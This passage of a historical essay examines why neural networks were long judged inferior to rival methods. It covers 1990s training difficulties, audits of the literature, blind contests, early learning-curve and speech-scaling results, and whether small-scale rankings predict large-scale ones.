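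The comparisons from Statlog to 2014 trained every network from scratch on a single small dataset, so they could not have detected the advantage of learning from other datasets first. For networks trained this way, the rankings held up for about 30 years. Networks eventually overtook trees by using what they had learned from millions of other datasets.

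## Complaints that neural networks were hard to train and results hard to reproduce

Benchmark scores don't measure the work needed to achieve them. The Statlog team had found networks laborious to set up, and many people who tried one got nothing useful. If good results came mainly from a few experienced laboratories, a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether they were due to the method or to the skill of the people using it.

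### Why training was a craft

Someone training a network in the mid-1990s had to choose the initial weights, the scale of the inputs, the number of hidden units, the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and when to stop. A bad choice of any one could ruin the result. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) analysed why, starting from a simple case. Suppose the error depends on one weight w and equals ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and h measures how sharply the error curves. A step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − ηh, so training converges only if η is below 2/h.

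Training is difficult when one learning rate has to suit weights with very different curvatures. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.021 makes the first weight overshoot and end up 10% further from its best value after every step. A learning rate of 0.01 brings the first weight to its best value in one step, but the second weight needs 459 steps to cover 99% of its distance. Badly scaled inputs cause this mismatch. For a unit that only adds up its weighted inputs, the curvature grows with the square of the input's size, so an input ten times larger produces a curvature 100 times greater. Putting the inputs on the same scale removes that difference.

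Training could fail if the initial weights were poorly chosen. If all the hidden units start with identical weights, they receive identical corrections and stay identical. If the weights are too large, the units get stuck on the flat parts of their curves. With 100 independent inputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size 1, the sum arriving at a unit is typically around 10 in size. The slope of the standard S-shaped curve there is about 1/5,500 of its maximum, so the weights hardly change. Dividing the initial weights by the square root of the number of inputs, here 10, solves this second problem.

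A network with one of these faults still produces answers. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) collects several examples, including a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that a misconfigured network will usually train anyway and "silently work a bit worse". An early example is Madaline I, a machine that Bernard Widrow's group finished the night before a technical meeting in the early 1960s. It performed well in the demonstration, but the group later discovered that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective. The machine had adapted to the defects. This tolerance of faults makes it hard for a beginner to tell a bad method from a mistake in the program.

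Experts knew many of the remedies, but Le Cun and colleagues wrote that these were "rarely exposed in serious technical publications". Their paper came out of a 1996 NIPS workshop called Tricks of the Trade and appeared in a 1998 book of the same name. The book's editors thought newcomers were wasting a lot of time because such knowledge stayed in people's heads or in the back pages of conference papers. So supporters of neural networks, as well as critics, complained that training them was a craft.

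### One short series and many ways to fail

The best record of an outsider's attempt to use neural networks is *Time series forecasting with neural networks* (Faraway and Chatfield, 1998). The two statisticians fitted small networks to a well-known series of 144 monthly totals of international airline passengers, keeping back the last 12 months as a test. They used free software to put themselves in the position of a statistician trying networks for the first time.

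Their first forecasts were ridiculous because the software's default settings limited every output to between 0 and 1, while the series ran from 104 to 622 (in thousands). After they corrected this, training still failed to converge sensibly because the initial weights did not suit numbers of that size. Dividing the data by 100 worked, but dividing by 1,000 caused convergence problems again.

Then they ran into local minima. A network with only nine weights ended up in seven different ones, depending on where it started, so they trained every later network at least 50 times and kept the run that fitted the training data best. But the seven minima were not very different in quality. The worst fitted the data about 9% less well than the best. The choice of inputs and hidden units mattered far more, as the typical errors calculated from their results show:

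| Model | Adjustable values | Error on months used for fitting | Error on the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using 1, 2 and 12 months earlier, two hidden units | 11 | 13,000 | 17,000 |
| Same inputs, four hidden units | 21 | 13,000 | 75,000 |
| Network using all of the previous 13 months, four hidden units | 61 | 5,000 | 59,000 |
| Network using only the previous 4 months, two hidden units | 13 | 25,000 | 221,000 |
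| Standard statistical model (Box–Jenkins) | 2 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Linear regression on three earlier months | 4 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

Adding two hidden units made the forecasts more than four times worse, but the fit hardly changed, so the user had little warning. The network with 61 weights scored best on a widely used statistical criterion for choosing between models. The best networks slightly outperformed the Box–Jenkins model, but a plain regression did as well. When Faraway and Chatfield held back 18 months instead of 12, the best network's typical error was about 27,000 passengers, compared with 18,000 for the Box–Jenkins model.

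Like the M3 results, this was good evidence that networks were a poor choice for short series, especially for a beginner, but it was not good evidence against using them for tasks such as reading digits. Faraway and Chatfield wrote that two series, the airline data and a set of sales figures, gave little insight into networks' general forecasting ability.

### What the audits found

Neural network researchers also worried about the quality of their own literature. *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1996) reviewed 414 articles from 1993 and 1994 in four leading neural network journals and found 190 that were mainly about learning algorithms for practical use. For each of the 190, it counted the problems used to test the algorithm and the existing algorithms used for comparison.

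Of these articles, 65% used no real-world data, and none used more than three real-world problems. Some used realistic simulations instead, but 29% used neither. A third made no comparison with any existing algorithm. Prechelt's standard, which he called very modest, was two real or realistic problems and one rival algorithm, and 78% of the articles failed it. The counting was lenient because Prechelt left out short notes and doubtful cases, although nobody double-checked the classifications.

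These numbers were good reason to distrust a typical new learning algorithm, but weaker evidence against neural networks in general. The articles mostly proposed changes to the standard training methods, whereas the zip code and cheque readers used ordinary backpropagation and processed real mail and cheques. The audit also did not show that other fields were more careful. In an earlier study of computer science publications, Prechelt and others had found that *Neural Computation*, one of the four journals, gave far more of its space than average to experimental evaluation.

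Prechelt had already advised researchers, in *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking* (1995), to use several problems, avoid common errors, make their results comparable with other people's, and describe their experiments fully enough for others to repeat them. Arthur Flexer, another network researcher, complained in 1995 that too few studies compared networks with statistical methods, and in 1996 set out minimum requirements for the statistical evaluation of network experiments and contrasted them with practice at the time.

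Forecasters were divided over neural networks. Chatfield (1993), in *Neural networks*, an editorial in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, asked whether they were a "forecasting breakthrough or passing fad". *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994), a review in the same journal, reported that some authors wanted networks to replace statistical models and others feared that networks were oversold.

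In 1998 Monica Adya and Fred Collopy assessed 48 studies that used neural networks for business forecasting and prediction, published between 1988 and 1994. Only 11 both tested networks properly against alternatives and implemented them well. Adya and Collopy added another 11 that had sound comparisons and favored networks despite flawed implementations, reasoning that a better network would only have improved the results. Of these 22 studies, 18 supported networks. But because the second group included only favorable studies, the first group gives a fairer figure, 7 out of 11. That record is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't support calling networks either a breakthrough or a fad.

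### Why people could not repeat a result

When someone fails to reproduce a success, the original claim may have been false or exaggerated, the published description may have left something out, or the person repeating the work may not have had enough computing power. These explanations have different implications for the method.

Some claims were exaggerated. Faraway and Chatfield criticize a 1996 study in which networks beat a standard model at predicting sunspots. The model came from the 1970 edition of a textbook whose 1994 edition said it was almost certainly inadequate. The network's forecasts may have been as accurate as the study reported, but beating a weak model proved little. *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, also from 1996, found that networks did significantly better than statistical methods. Faraway and Chatfield thought it might have overstated its case, because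 an earlier study using some of the same data had reached a different conclusion. But experts in each statistical method had prepared the forecasts used for comparison, so those forecasts were not obviously weak. Cases like these should make a reader discount the particular claim and similar claims that nobody has checked.

Faraway and Chatfield chose the airline series partly to see whether they could replicate promising results that Tang and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, had published in 1991. They could not make a proper attempt because the paper gave few details of how Tang's group had fitted the networks. Readers had to guess, for instance, that the group had divided the data by 1,000, the scaling that caused trouble in Faraway and Chatfield's own program. Some of the 1991 networks also seemed to have more weights than there were observations. Even the 1989 zip code paper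 left out details needed to rebuild its network. Missing details leave a result unconfirmed, but they are not evidence that it was wrong.

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, once failed to train a neural network, apparently for lack of computing power. In a 2020 podcast interview, Biewald's *Peter Norvig*, he recalled that Geoffrey Hinton visited Berkeley in about 1981, when Norvig was a graduate student. Norvig and some fellow students were so impressed that they built a network from scratch. It learned a simple logical function and then something slightly harder. When they gave it a real problem, it ran overnight and for another day without converging, so they went back to systems based on hand-written knowledge. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds.

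That may be right, but the students had no way to tell a slow run from one that would never succeed. If their learning rate was too high, training would also have failed on a faster computer, only sooner. Norvig's date is also five years before the paper that made backpropagation famous, so they may have been using a different training method. A faster computer would certainly have let them try other settings.

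Norvig also had doubts about these successes. He remembered researchers working on digit recognition discussing what change to make for "sample number 347", and he thought their networks were overfitted. But he added that the networks did better than other approaches, and that this should have been a sign. Lukas Biewald, who was interviewing him, recalled the machine learning researcher Daphne Koller saying in about 2003 that the best handwriting recognition systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. By these accounts, people knew about the successes but discounted them because of how they were achieved.

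Tuning a system to individual test digits would make its error rate look too low. This criticism applied less to the cheque readers, which had to read millions of cheques their designers had never seen. In 2019 Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou recovered 50,000 test digits that had been left out of the published MNIST set. They found that error rates on these digits were slightly different but that the ranking of methods was broadly reliable, so the overfitting on MNIST was real but small.

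### Contests in which entrants could not see the answers

A blind contest avoids most of these problems, because the organizers choose the data and withhold the test answers. Networks generally did well in the Santa Fe forecasting competition of the early 1990s, where some series had thousands of observations and clearly nonlinear behavior. On a series of exchange rates, however, a network that had fitted the training data did no better than assuming that the rate would not change. The organizers reported that "black-box" approaches generally failed, and that every successful entrant had explored the data before applying an algorithm. The networks' success was therefore partly due to the skill of the people using them.

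Some researchers were trying to replace that skill with probability theory. A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, updates it with the training data, and averages the predictions of many plausible networks instead of relying on one set of weights. MacKay used a version of this approach to win a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use. He pointed out that it could adjust the penalties on large weights during training. It also needed no separate validation set, so all the data could be used for training.

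Radford Neal developed a version that draws random samples of the weights, and used it in one of these contests, the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge. The challenge had five datasets with up to 100,000 features, many of them deliberately useless, and one dataset had only 100 training examples. These conditions seemed to suit SVMs, whose supporters stressed how well they handled large numbers of features. *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, a set of slides by the organizers, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, reports that about 78 entrants made 1,863 trial entries over 12 weeks, and that Neal and Jianguo Zhang were the overall winners.

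They first reduced the number of inputs with simple statistical tests and other methods. Their networks then gave each remaining input its own adjustable scale, so that training could reduce the influence of unhelpful inputs. They combined these networks with Dirichlet diffusion trees, a different Bayesian method that arranges similar cases in a tree, so the networks alone do not account for the result. In a later edition of their textbook, the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman applied similar preprocessing to several rival methods. Bayesian neural networks still performed best, though not always by a statistically significant margin, and boosted ordinary networks nearly matched them with the same reduced set of inputs.

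The win did not change many minds. The foreword to Guyon, Gunn and colleagues' *Feature Extraction* (2006), a book about the challenge, joked that the winners' fans were looking for proof that it had not been a fluke, while SVM fans were already waiting for a rematch. A single contest could not settle the matter, particularly as Neal was one of the world's leading experts on Bayesian networks, but the win was direct evidence against the idea that networks succeeded only when their own designers chose the test.

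### What unreliability says about a method's limits

Ordinary users' results are a poor guide to a method's potential because they mostly reflect how much of the necessary knowledge those users have. The best results that are confirmed by an independent test are a better guide.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten combinations of settings works well. A student who tries three has a 27% chance of finding a good one, while someone who tries 50 has a more than 99% chance. Those 50 attempts take over three months at two days per run, but only about four hours at five minutes per run. Experience also saves time, because an expert can rule out most of the bad combinations before starting. If computers were going to get faster and experts' tricks were going to spread, a sceptic should have expected the gap between beginners and experts to shrink. The square-root rule for initial weights,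 for example, became routine, and software now applies rules of that kind automatically.

Beginners' failures were also less independent than they seemed. The LessWrong essay *magna alta doctrina* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, later recalling that people had "tried neural nets and none of it worked". If many of those people had slow computers and badly scaled inputs, their failures together provided little more evidence than a single failure would have.

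Failures by experts deserved much more weight, as evidence that neural networks had reached their limit, than any number of runs that failed to converge. LeCun knew the training tricks as well as anyone and had the patience to use them, but he still got poor results on larger and more complex images in the 1990s. Even he, however, could only try networks and datasets small enough for his computers to handle.

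## Published evidence that error fell with more data and larger networks

LeCun's poor results on larger images could not show whether much larger networks trained on much more data would have done better. A steady fall in error each time researchers enlarged a network and its training data would have given a sceptic some reason to expect further falls. Branwen asked what graph a sceptic should have believed, and could not remember any from the period. A few such graphs existed, and the most informative came from speech recognition.

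### Learning curves at Bell Labs

A learning curve plots a method's error against the amount of training data. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used such curves to solve a practical problem at Bell Labs. Training one digit reader on all 60,000 available examples took about three weeks, so the laboratory could not do it for every design. They proposed measuring each design's errors on a few smaller training sets and extrapolating with a simple formula:

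test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

Here l is the number of training examples, a is the error that both curves approach as data accumulate, b describes how far from a they start, and α describes how quickly they converge. The sum of the two errors is 2a, and their difference is 2b/l^α, which is a straight line when plotted against l on logarithmic axes.

Suppose a hypothetical network has 14% test error and 6% training error after training on 1,000 examples, and 12% and 8% after 4,000. The two errors add up to 20% both times, so a is half of that, 10%. Their difference halves from 8 points to 4 when the data quadruple, so α is 1/2. With 16,000 examples, the difference should halve again to 2 points, making the test error 11%.

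For a simple classifier with a flat boundary, the formula accurately predicted the errors at 15,360 digits from measurements on up to 2,560. Cortes and colleagues then tried it on a version of LeNet, the Bell Labs convolutional network, with extra sets of filters. From three measurements, they predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one when trained on all 60,000 examples. They trained it for three weeks, and the result was close to the prediction.

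Cortes and Vapnik, two of the main developers of SVMs, co-wrote this paper, so they knew that a neural network's gains from extra data could be predictable.

But the formula describes a single network of fixed size, whose error can never fall below a floor, a. It does not predict how much lower the floor would be for a larger network. Cortes and colleagues also found that harder tasks had higher floors and smaller values of α. A sceptic could therefore have expected slower progress on photographs than on digits.

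The group's next paper, *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* (Cortes, Jackel and Chiang, 1994), proposed a way to estimate how far errors and gaps in a database limit the accuracy of any classifier trained on it, and applied it to predicting failures in telephone company equipment. Both papers were meant to help decide where to put effort on a particular project, not to make forecasts about neural networks in general.

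### A speech recognizer that improved with size

In speech recognition, the evidence before 1998 suggested that networks gained little from extra data. A Cambridge thesis, *Data selection and model combination in connectionist speech recognition* (1997), reported that very large collections of recordings had exposed a problem with the network approach. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* (Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, 1999) described the same impression from earlier publications, that networks did well with moderate amounts of speech but did not seem to benefit from much more.

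A likely reason is that the networks had stayed small. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) had shared the concern. In *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, they used recurrent networks with only about 80,000 weights because their training hardware did not have enough memory for more. A network of that size may have little room to improve, however much speech it is trained on.

Dan Ellis and Nelson Morgan, at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, had faster special-purpose hardware, so they could test larger networks. Their task was to transcribe American radio and television news, for which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a yearly evaluation. The networks were simple. Each took in nine consecutive slices of sound, passed them through one hidden layer, and estimated which of 54 speech sounds the middle slice belonged to.

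The Berkeley researchers trained 16 networks, combining four sizes (500 to 4,000 hidden units) with four amounts of speech (about 9 to 74 hours). Robinson and colleagues, who worked with them, report large reductions in the word error rate across the whole range when network and data grew together. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. For example, Ellis (1998) reported in a talk that September, *Speech Recognition at ICSI*, that making both the network and the training set four times larger had cut the rate from 40% to about 33%.

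The group then doubled both again, using a different way of representing the sound. Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, gave these results for the new representation:

| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | Word error rate, network alone | Word error rate, combined with recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
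| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Ellis and Morgan (1999) concluded in *Size matters* that more data and more weights both helped. Their largest network had about 2.5 million weights, many times more than LeCun's 1998 digit reader. They wrote that they were still surprised that such a simple system worked so well. When training time was limited, about 25 training slices per weight gave the best results. But they warned that doubling both the data and the system brought diminishing returns for the largest systems.

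The table does not isolate the effect of size, because the training labels also changed. These labels identified the speech sound in each slice. The researchers assigned them with an existing recognizer and improved them over time. The first two rows used the same labels, but the 8,000-unit network used a version two revisions later. An earlier revision had by itself lowered the error of the 2,000-unit network from 39.4% to 38.6%. Better labels therefore probably explain part of the last improvement. They may also explain why it was larger than the one before it, despite the diminishing returns that Ellis and Morgan reported.

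Design mattered as well as size. In a more thorough test, Robinson and colleagues' small recurrent networks had an error rate of 27.2%, compared with 29.7% for the 8,000-unit network. The comparison was uneven, because the large network received only the frequencies that a telephone carries. The researchers had designed it to complement the recurrent networks, and combining them reduced the error to 25.4%. Still, a reader in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that a good design helped as much as adding a great many weights.

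### What a reader in 1999 could have extrapolated

The combined system entered DARPA's 1998 evaluation alongside conventional recognizers, which identified speech sounds using mixtures of bell-shaped curves instead of a network. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) lists the combined system's error rates on the two halves of the test as 21.7% and 20.0%. Five conventional systems had rates between 12.4% and 15.7%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest rate for the whole test as 13.5%, so the network system made over 50% more errors than the best one. Robinson and colleagues put the gap at about 30%, which is too low given these figures.

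Someone who had seen the Berkeley results could have estimated how much larger the networks would have to be to close this gap:

1. Assume that error is proportional to s^(−α), where s is the factor by which both the network and its training data grow. The network's error fell from 38.6% to 31.6% when s rose from 1 to 4, so α = ln(38.6/31.6)/ln 4 ≈ 0.144. Each doubling removes about 9.5% of the errors.
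2. Getting from the system's average of 20.85% to 13.5% then takes s = (20.85/13.5)^(1/0.144), or about 20.
3. Starting from the largest network, that means about 160,000 hidden units and 2,900 hours of transcribed speech.
4. The amount of computation grows with the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data, so it rises by a factor of about 20², or 400. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a training run that still takes three weeks becomes possible after about 13 years.

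Thirteen years from late 1998 is late 2011, when networks were in fact starting to take over speech recognition. The growth factor looks good too. According to Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, the later networks typically had 10 to 100 times as many weights as the early ones. But the agreement is mostly luck. The later networks also had more layers and distinguished many more categories of sound, and the estimate changes greatly with the choice of results:

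| Results used | Fall in error per doubling | Growth needed in network and data | Speech needed | Hardware progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, all three sizes | 9.5% | 20 times | 2,900 hours | 13 years |
| Network alone, first two sizes (same labels) | 8.5% | 29 times | 4,100 hours | 15 years |
| Combined system, all three sizes | 6.1% | 120 times | 17,000 hours | 21 years |
| Combined system, first two sizes (same labels) | 3.6% | 3,600 times | 500,000 hours | 35 years |

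The combined system is closer to what the group entered in the evaluation. However, its figures come from enlarging only one part while the recurrent networks stayed the same size, so they probably underestimate the benefit of enlarging the whole system.

All four estimates assume that every doubling removes the same percentage of errors. If there were a floor, as in the Bell Labs formula, the error rate would fall more slowly and might level off before reaching 13.5%. Two or three results are too few to rule that out. The estimates also combine different tests: Ellis measured the trend on about half an hour of speech from the 1997 evaluation, using a fast search that raised the error rates, whereas the gap comes from the full 1998 evaluation. The half-hour sample had about 5,900 words, enough to make a fall of three or four points unlikely to be chance but too few to measure the slope precisely.

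Some of the gap also had causes other than size. Robinson and colleagues blamed much of it on their system's inability to adapt to each speaker and to the recording conditions. The standard adaptation technique adjusted the bell-shaped curves of a conventional recognizer, so it did not work on a network. Ellis estimated that adaptation and similar adjustments usually removed 10% to 20% of errors. A 15% reduction in the network system's errors would have cut the estimate of 13 years to about eight.

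The greater difficulty was that conventional recognizers were improving too. Woodland, Hain and colleagues reported in *The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* that their conventional recognizer made 13% fewer errors than it had a year earlier on the same test. On the most favorable estimate in the table, faster hardware alone would have reduced the networks' errors by a little over 3% a year. Network researchers could have copied some of the improvements in conventional recognizers, such as better statistics on which words follow which, and those recognizers could not keep improving by 13% a year forever. But a reader in 1999 could not have calculated when networks would take the lead. The networks' results supported a weaker conclusion, that networks had not reached their limit and that finding it would take far more speech and computing power than anyone then had.

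### Whether extra data favored networks over their rivals

The Berkeley results were a reason to prefer networks only if other methods gained less from more data. Woodland and colleagues also doubled their training speech in 1998, from about 70 hours to 140. With speaker adaptation and their other adjustments in place, their recognizer's error rate fell from 16.8% to 16.4%, a relative drop of about 2%. The Berkeley network's error had fallen by 8.5% when the researchers doubled its size and training data without changing the labels.

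The experiments were too different to establish the large advantage for networks that these results suggest. Woodland and colleagues added data without making their model much larger, whereas the Berkeley group doubled both. The conventional system also had fewer easy errors left to remove, and before adaptation it had gained more from extra data, up to 0.9 points. When the Berkeley network was combined with the recurrent ones, its first doubling removed only 3.6% of errors. Nobody seems to have enlarged both kinds of recognizer together on the same recordings. Ellis noted in the September talk that researchers using other approaches had reached similar conclusions about size.

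The best-known demonstration that more data reduced error mostly involved methods other than neural networks. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, published in 2001 by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research, tested programs that used the surrounding text to choose between words people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Earlier work on this task had typically used a million words of training text or less, while Banko and Brill used up to a billion. They tested four simple methods, including a perceptron. All four improved by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and none had clearly levelled off at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their effort between developing new algorithms and collecting text.

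Their results were strong evidence that researchers were underestimating the value of more data, and that a method could do better than it did when trained on a million words. The experiments did not test networks with hidden layers, so they provided no evidence for such networks. If anything, a reader might have concluded that the choice of method mattered less than people thought.

Networks had one advantage over SVMs as datasets grew. The time backpropagation takes for one pass through the training set grows in proportion to the number of examples. An SVM compares examples with each other, and the time standard training methods take grows roughly with the square of that number or faster. The 142 hours of news contained 32 million slices of sound, which form about 10¹⁵ pairs. There were ways to avoid making most of these comparisons, but a kernel method could not simply have replaced the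 network in the Berkeley experiment. A researcher who expected datasets to keep growing therefore had reason to doubt that SVMs would stay ahead, even without knowing whether networks would replace them.

### How much of this evidence researchers saw

Only a handful of curves plotting error against data or network size seem to have been published between 1993 and 2001, and most covered a narrow range. Researchers at Bell Labs used results from smaller training sets to predict a network's error when trained on 60,000 digits. LeCun and colleagues' 1998 paper on document recognition included a graph of error after training on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, which suggested that more data would reduce the error further. In *Generalization in neural speech synthesis*, Cawley and Edgington identified the amount of training data as the main limit on networks that produced speech, and began measuring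 how much the networks needed. The Berkeley experiments covered about a sixteenfold range in both data and hidden units. Banko and Brill covered about a thousandfold range, but their methods were not the ones in dispute.

These results also reached different audiences. The Bell Labs paper appeared at NIPS, where machine learning researchers would have seen it, but it was about saving time on digit recognition. Ellis and Morgan presented theirs at a signal processing conference, and Banko and Brill published theirs in computational linguistics. Few people outside the Berkeley group could have repeated its largest experiment, which ran for three weeks on special hardware and made about 10¹⁵ updates to individual weights. There was no comparable curve for large networks on the ordinary photographs that vision researchers cared about.

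A graph relevant to Branwen's question did exist by 1999, but it covered one task and came from one group, whose full system was still well behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a trend had a 70% probability if networks were going to become the dominant method and 40% if they were not, since other methods also improve with data. A researcher who had given networks a 12% chance should then have raised that estimate to about 19%. This increase would have justified funding a larger experiment, but not expecting networks to become dominant. Similar curves from several unrelated tasks would have justified a much larger increase.

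Broad evidence of that kind came only in 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and looked for the best network size for each amount. In all four areas, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Better designs lowered error at every amount of data but hardly changed the exponent. The exponent of 0.144 from the three Berkeley networks is within that range, although Hestness and colleagues used different measures of error and the changing labels make the Berkeley figure uncertain.

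## Whether rankings at small scale predict rankings at large scale

Ellis and Morgan's results showed how one kind of network improved as it grew. To judge whether networks would overtake a rival method, a researcher needed performance curves for both over the same range. Most comparisons of the period tested each method at a single training-set size, usually the size of the available dataset. Such a test ranks the methods at that size, but it predicts their ranking at a larger size only if the two curves don't cross in between.

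### How two learning curves can cross

With different letters, the Bell Labs formula for test error is

error = a·n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training examples, c is the floor, a sets the starting height above it and b the speed of the fall. Take two invented methods. Method A is simple and learns quickly but can't represent fine detail, so a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 10%. Method B is more flexible and needs more examples, with a = 2, b = 0.3 and c = 2%.

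| Training examples | Method A | Method B | Method B if its floor were 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.2% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 5.2% | 12.1% |

With 1,000 examples, A makes about half as many errors as B. Their error rates are equal at about 37,000 examples, and with a million, B makes about half as many errors as A.

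Testing both methods at 1,000 and 10,000 examples can't establish whether B will overtake A, because two measurements of B can't determine the three unknown numbers in its curve. B's error falls by 12.6 points between those sizes and A's by only 2.2, which is a good reason to suspect that B will overtake. But the last column shows another curve (a = 29.5, b = 0.763, c = 12%) that matches B at both sizes and never catches A. A third measurement between 1,000 and 10,000 would help only if it were precise, because the two versions of B never differ by more than 1.6 points in that range.

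### Trees against logistic regression

Researchers had clear evidence by 2003 that learning curves cross on real datasets. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared decision trees with logistic regression on 36 yes-or-no problems, with datasets ranging from about a thousand examples to two million. They trained both methods on larger and larger samples of each dataset, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results.

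Only 14 of the 36 datasets had the same method in the lead at every sample size. On 15 the learning curves crossed, and on the other seven the methods were indistinguishable or the result was mixed. Where the curves crossed, logistic regression usually led on small samples and trees overtook it on larger ones. On a set of patent records, trees needed more than 100,000 training examples to overtake it.

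Perlich and colleagues also worked out how far the choice of sample size could bias a comparison. Trees had 22 wins, 13 ties and one loss against logistic regression at the sample size most favorable to trees on each dataset, but eight wins, 14 ties and 14 losses at the size most favorable to logistic regression. They concluded that the common practice of choosing a method on a small sample and then scaling it up was risky.

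The results of Perlich and colleagues cast doubt on part of an earlier ranking. Lim and colleagues had found logistic regression more accurate than C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, but their training sets averaged only 900 examples. The learning curves in the later study ended at an average of 60,000. Perlich and colleagues also improved the trees by bagging them, so training set size was not the only difference between the studies.

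Before this study, informed researchers could reasonably have thought that learning curves rarely crossed. In 1996 Ron Kohavi compared trees with another simple method on nine datasets. On eight of them, one method stayed ahead throughout, and he judged that in most cases "even with much more data, the learning curves will not cross". According to Perlich and colleagues, learning curves had been common in machine learning papers more than a decade earlier but were rare by 2003.

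Their study suggested where a flexible method would do best, although it did not include neural networks. Trees won on 19 of the 21 datasets whose attributes separated the two classes well, while logistic regression usually won on noisier ones. In a 1998 medical study, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues had suspected the same of flexible methods in general. People can label digits and everyday photographs with few mistakes, so by this rule networks were more promising for classifying images than for, say, predicting which borrowers will default.

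### Branwen's trap

Crossing curves are central to the "epistemic trap" in Branwen's defence of the sceptics. The argument has several steps:

1. When data and computing power are scarce, researchers can beat a general method by building their own knowledge into a more specialized one.
2. Nobody can afford to run either method at a much larger scale, so nobody sees that the specialized one would gain less from it.
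3. Researchers and money go to the specialized method, which improves further, while the general one stays poorly developed.
4. Computers get cheaper, but the general method's record is so bad that few people take projections of its future seriously.
5. Eventually the hardware is so cheap that a few enthusiasts can get undeniable results with almost no funding.

Branwen thinks a supercomputer would not have easily solved the problem, because finding the right techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would have paid supercomputer prices for those.

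The history of networks only partly fits this account. Speech recognition fits well, since the networks were behind and improved as they grew. Image recognition also fits, because people made SVMs competitive by designing features for them. But on handwritten digits networks were among the best methods even at small scale, and they did respectably in the large benchmark comparisons. The network that won in 2012 also had knowledge about images built into its convolutional design, so it was not especially general, whereas an SVM with a Gaussian kernel can in principle learn any continuous function.

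More seriously, the argument would excuse almost any failing method whose supporters ask for more resources. Supporters of Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write out common sense as explicit rules, also expected its value to show once it had grown much larger, but decades of additions did not turn it into a general method. If a field has 20 methods that lose at small scale and one of them will eventually win, the trap argument applies equally well to all 20, because poor early results are to be expected from every one of them.

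The rate of improvement with more data could separate them. A supporter of method B in the table could have asked for enough money to go from 1,000 examples to 10,000. If B had then improved no faster than A, the request for 100,000 would have been much weaker. Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the idea that intelligence comes from simple networks at very large scale as hard to prove in advance. That is true, but a funder needs only enough evidence to justify the next, somewhat larger experiment.

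Banko and Brill's 2001 study, one of the essay's examples of networks overtaking other methods at larger scale, does not fit because it tested no networks with hidden layers. A better example is Koehn and Knowles's 2017 comparison of translation programs, in which a neural network did far worse than the older statistical method with little training text and better with a great deal. But by then most of the field already favored networks.

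The trap also does not fully explain why there were so few graphs to believe. Habit was part of the reason, because researchers can always extend a curve to smaller scales by training on less data. Halving both a network and its training set cuts the compute for a run to about a quarter, so a series of smaller runs (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on) adds only about a third to the compute for the largest one. Anyone who could train a network and an SVM on 60,000 digits could have plotted both curves from 1,000 digits upward. Digits might have been too easy to reveal much, but researchers could have done the same with any other dataset.

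### A plea for higher error rates

Bourlard (1995) made a related argument in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, complaining that the field pursued only approaches that reduced the word error rate. People had tuned the leading recognizers for years, so almost any sufficiently new approach would at first make them worse. Bourlard promised examples of recognizers whose error rates had risen, in one case to 130%, before they eventually improved. (Extra words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.) Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) expanded the argument into a journal article with the same title.

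Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, made the same point by picturing a landscape in which height stands for error. Someone who only walks downhill will reach the bottom of the nearest valley, but reaching a deeper one may require climbing a ridge. They also thought researchers heard too little about failures. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely seen anyone submit a negative result, and they suspected that authors were censoring themselves. They wanted researchers to push a new technique until it stopped working and to publish the point at which it failed.

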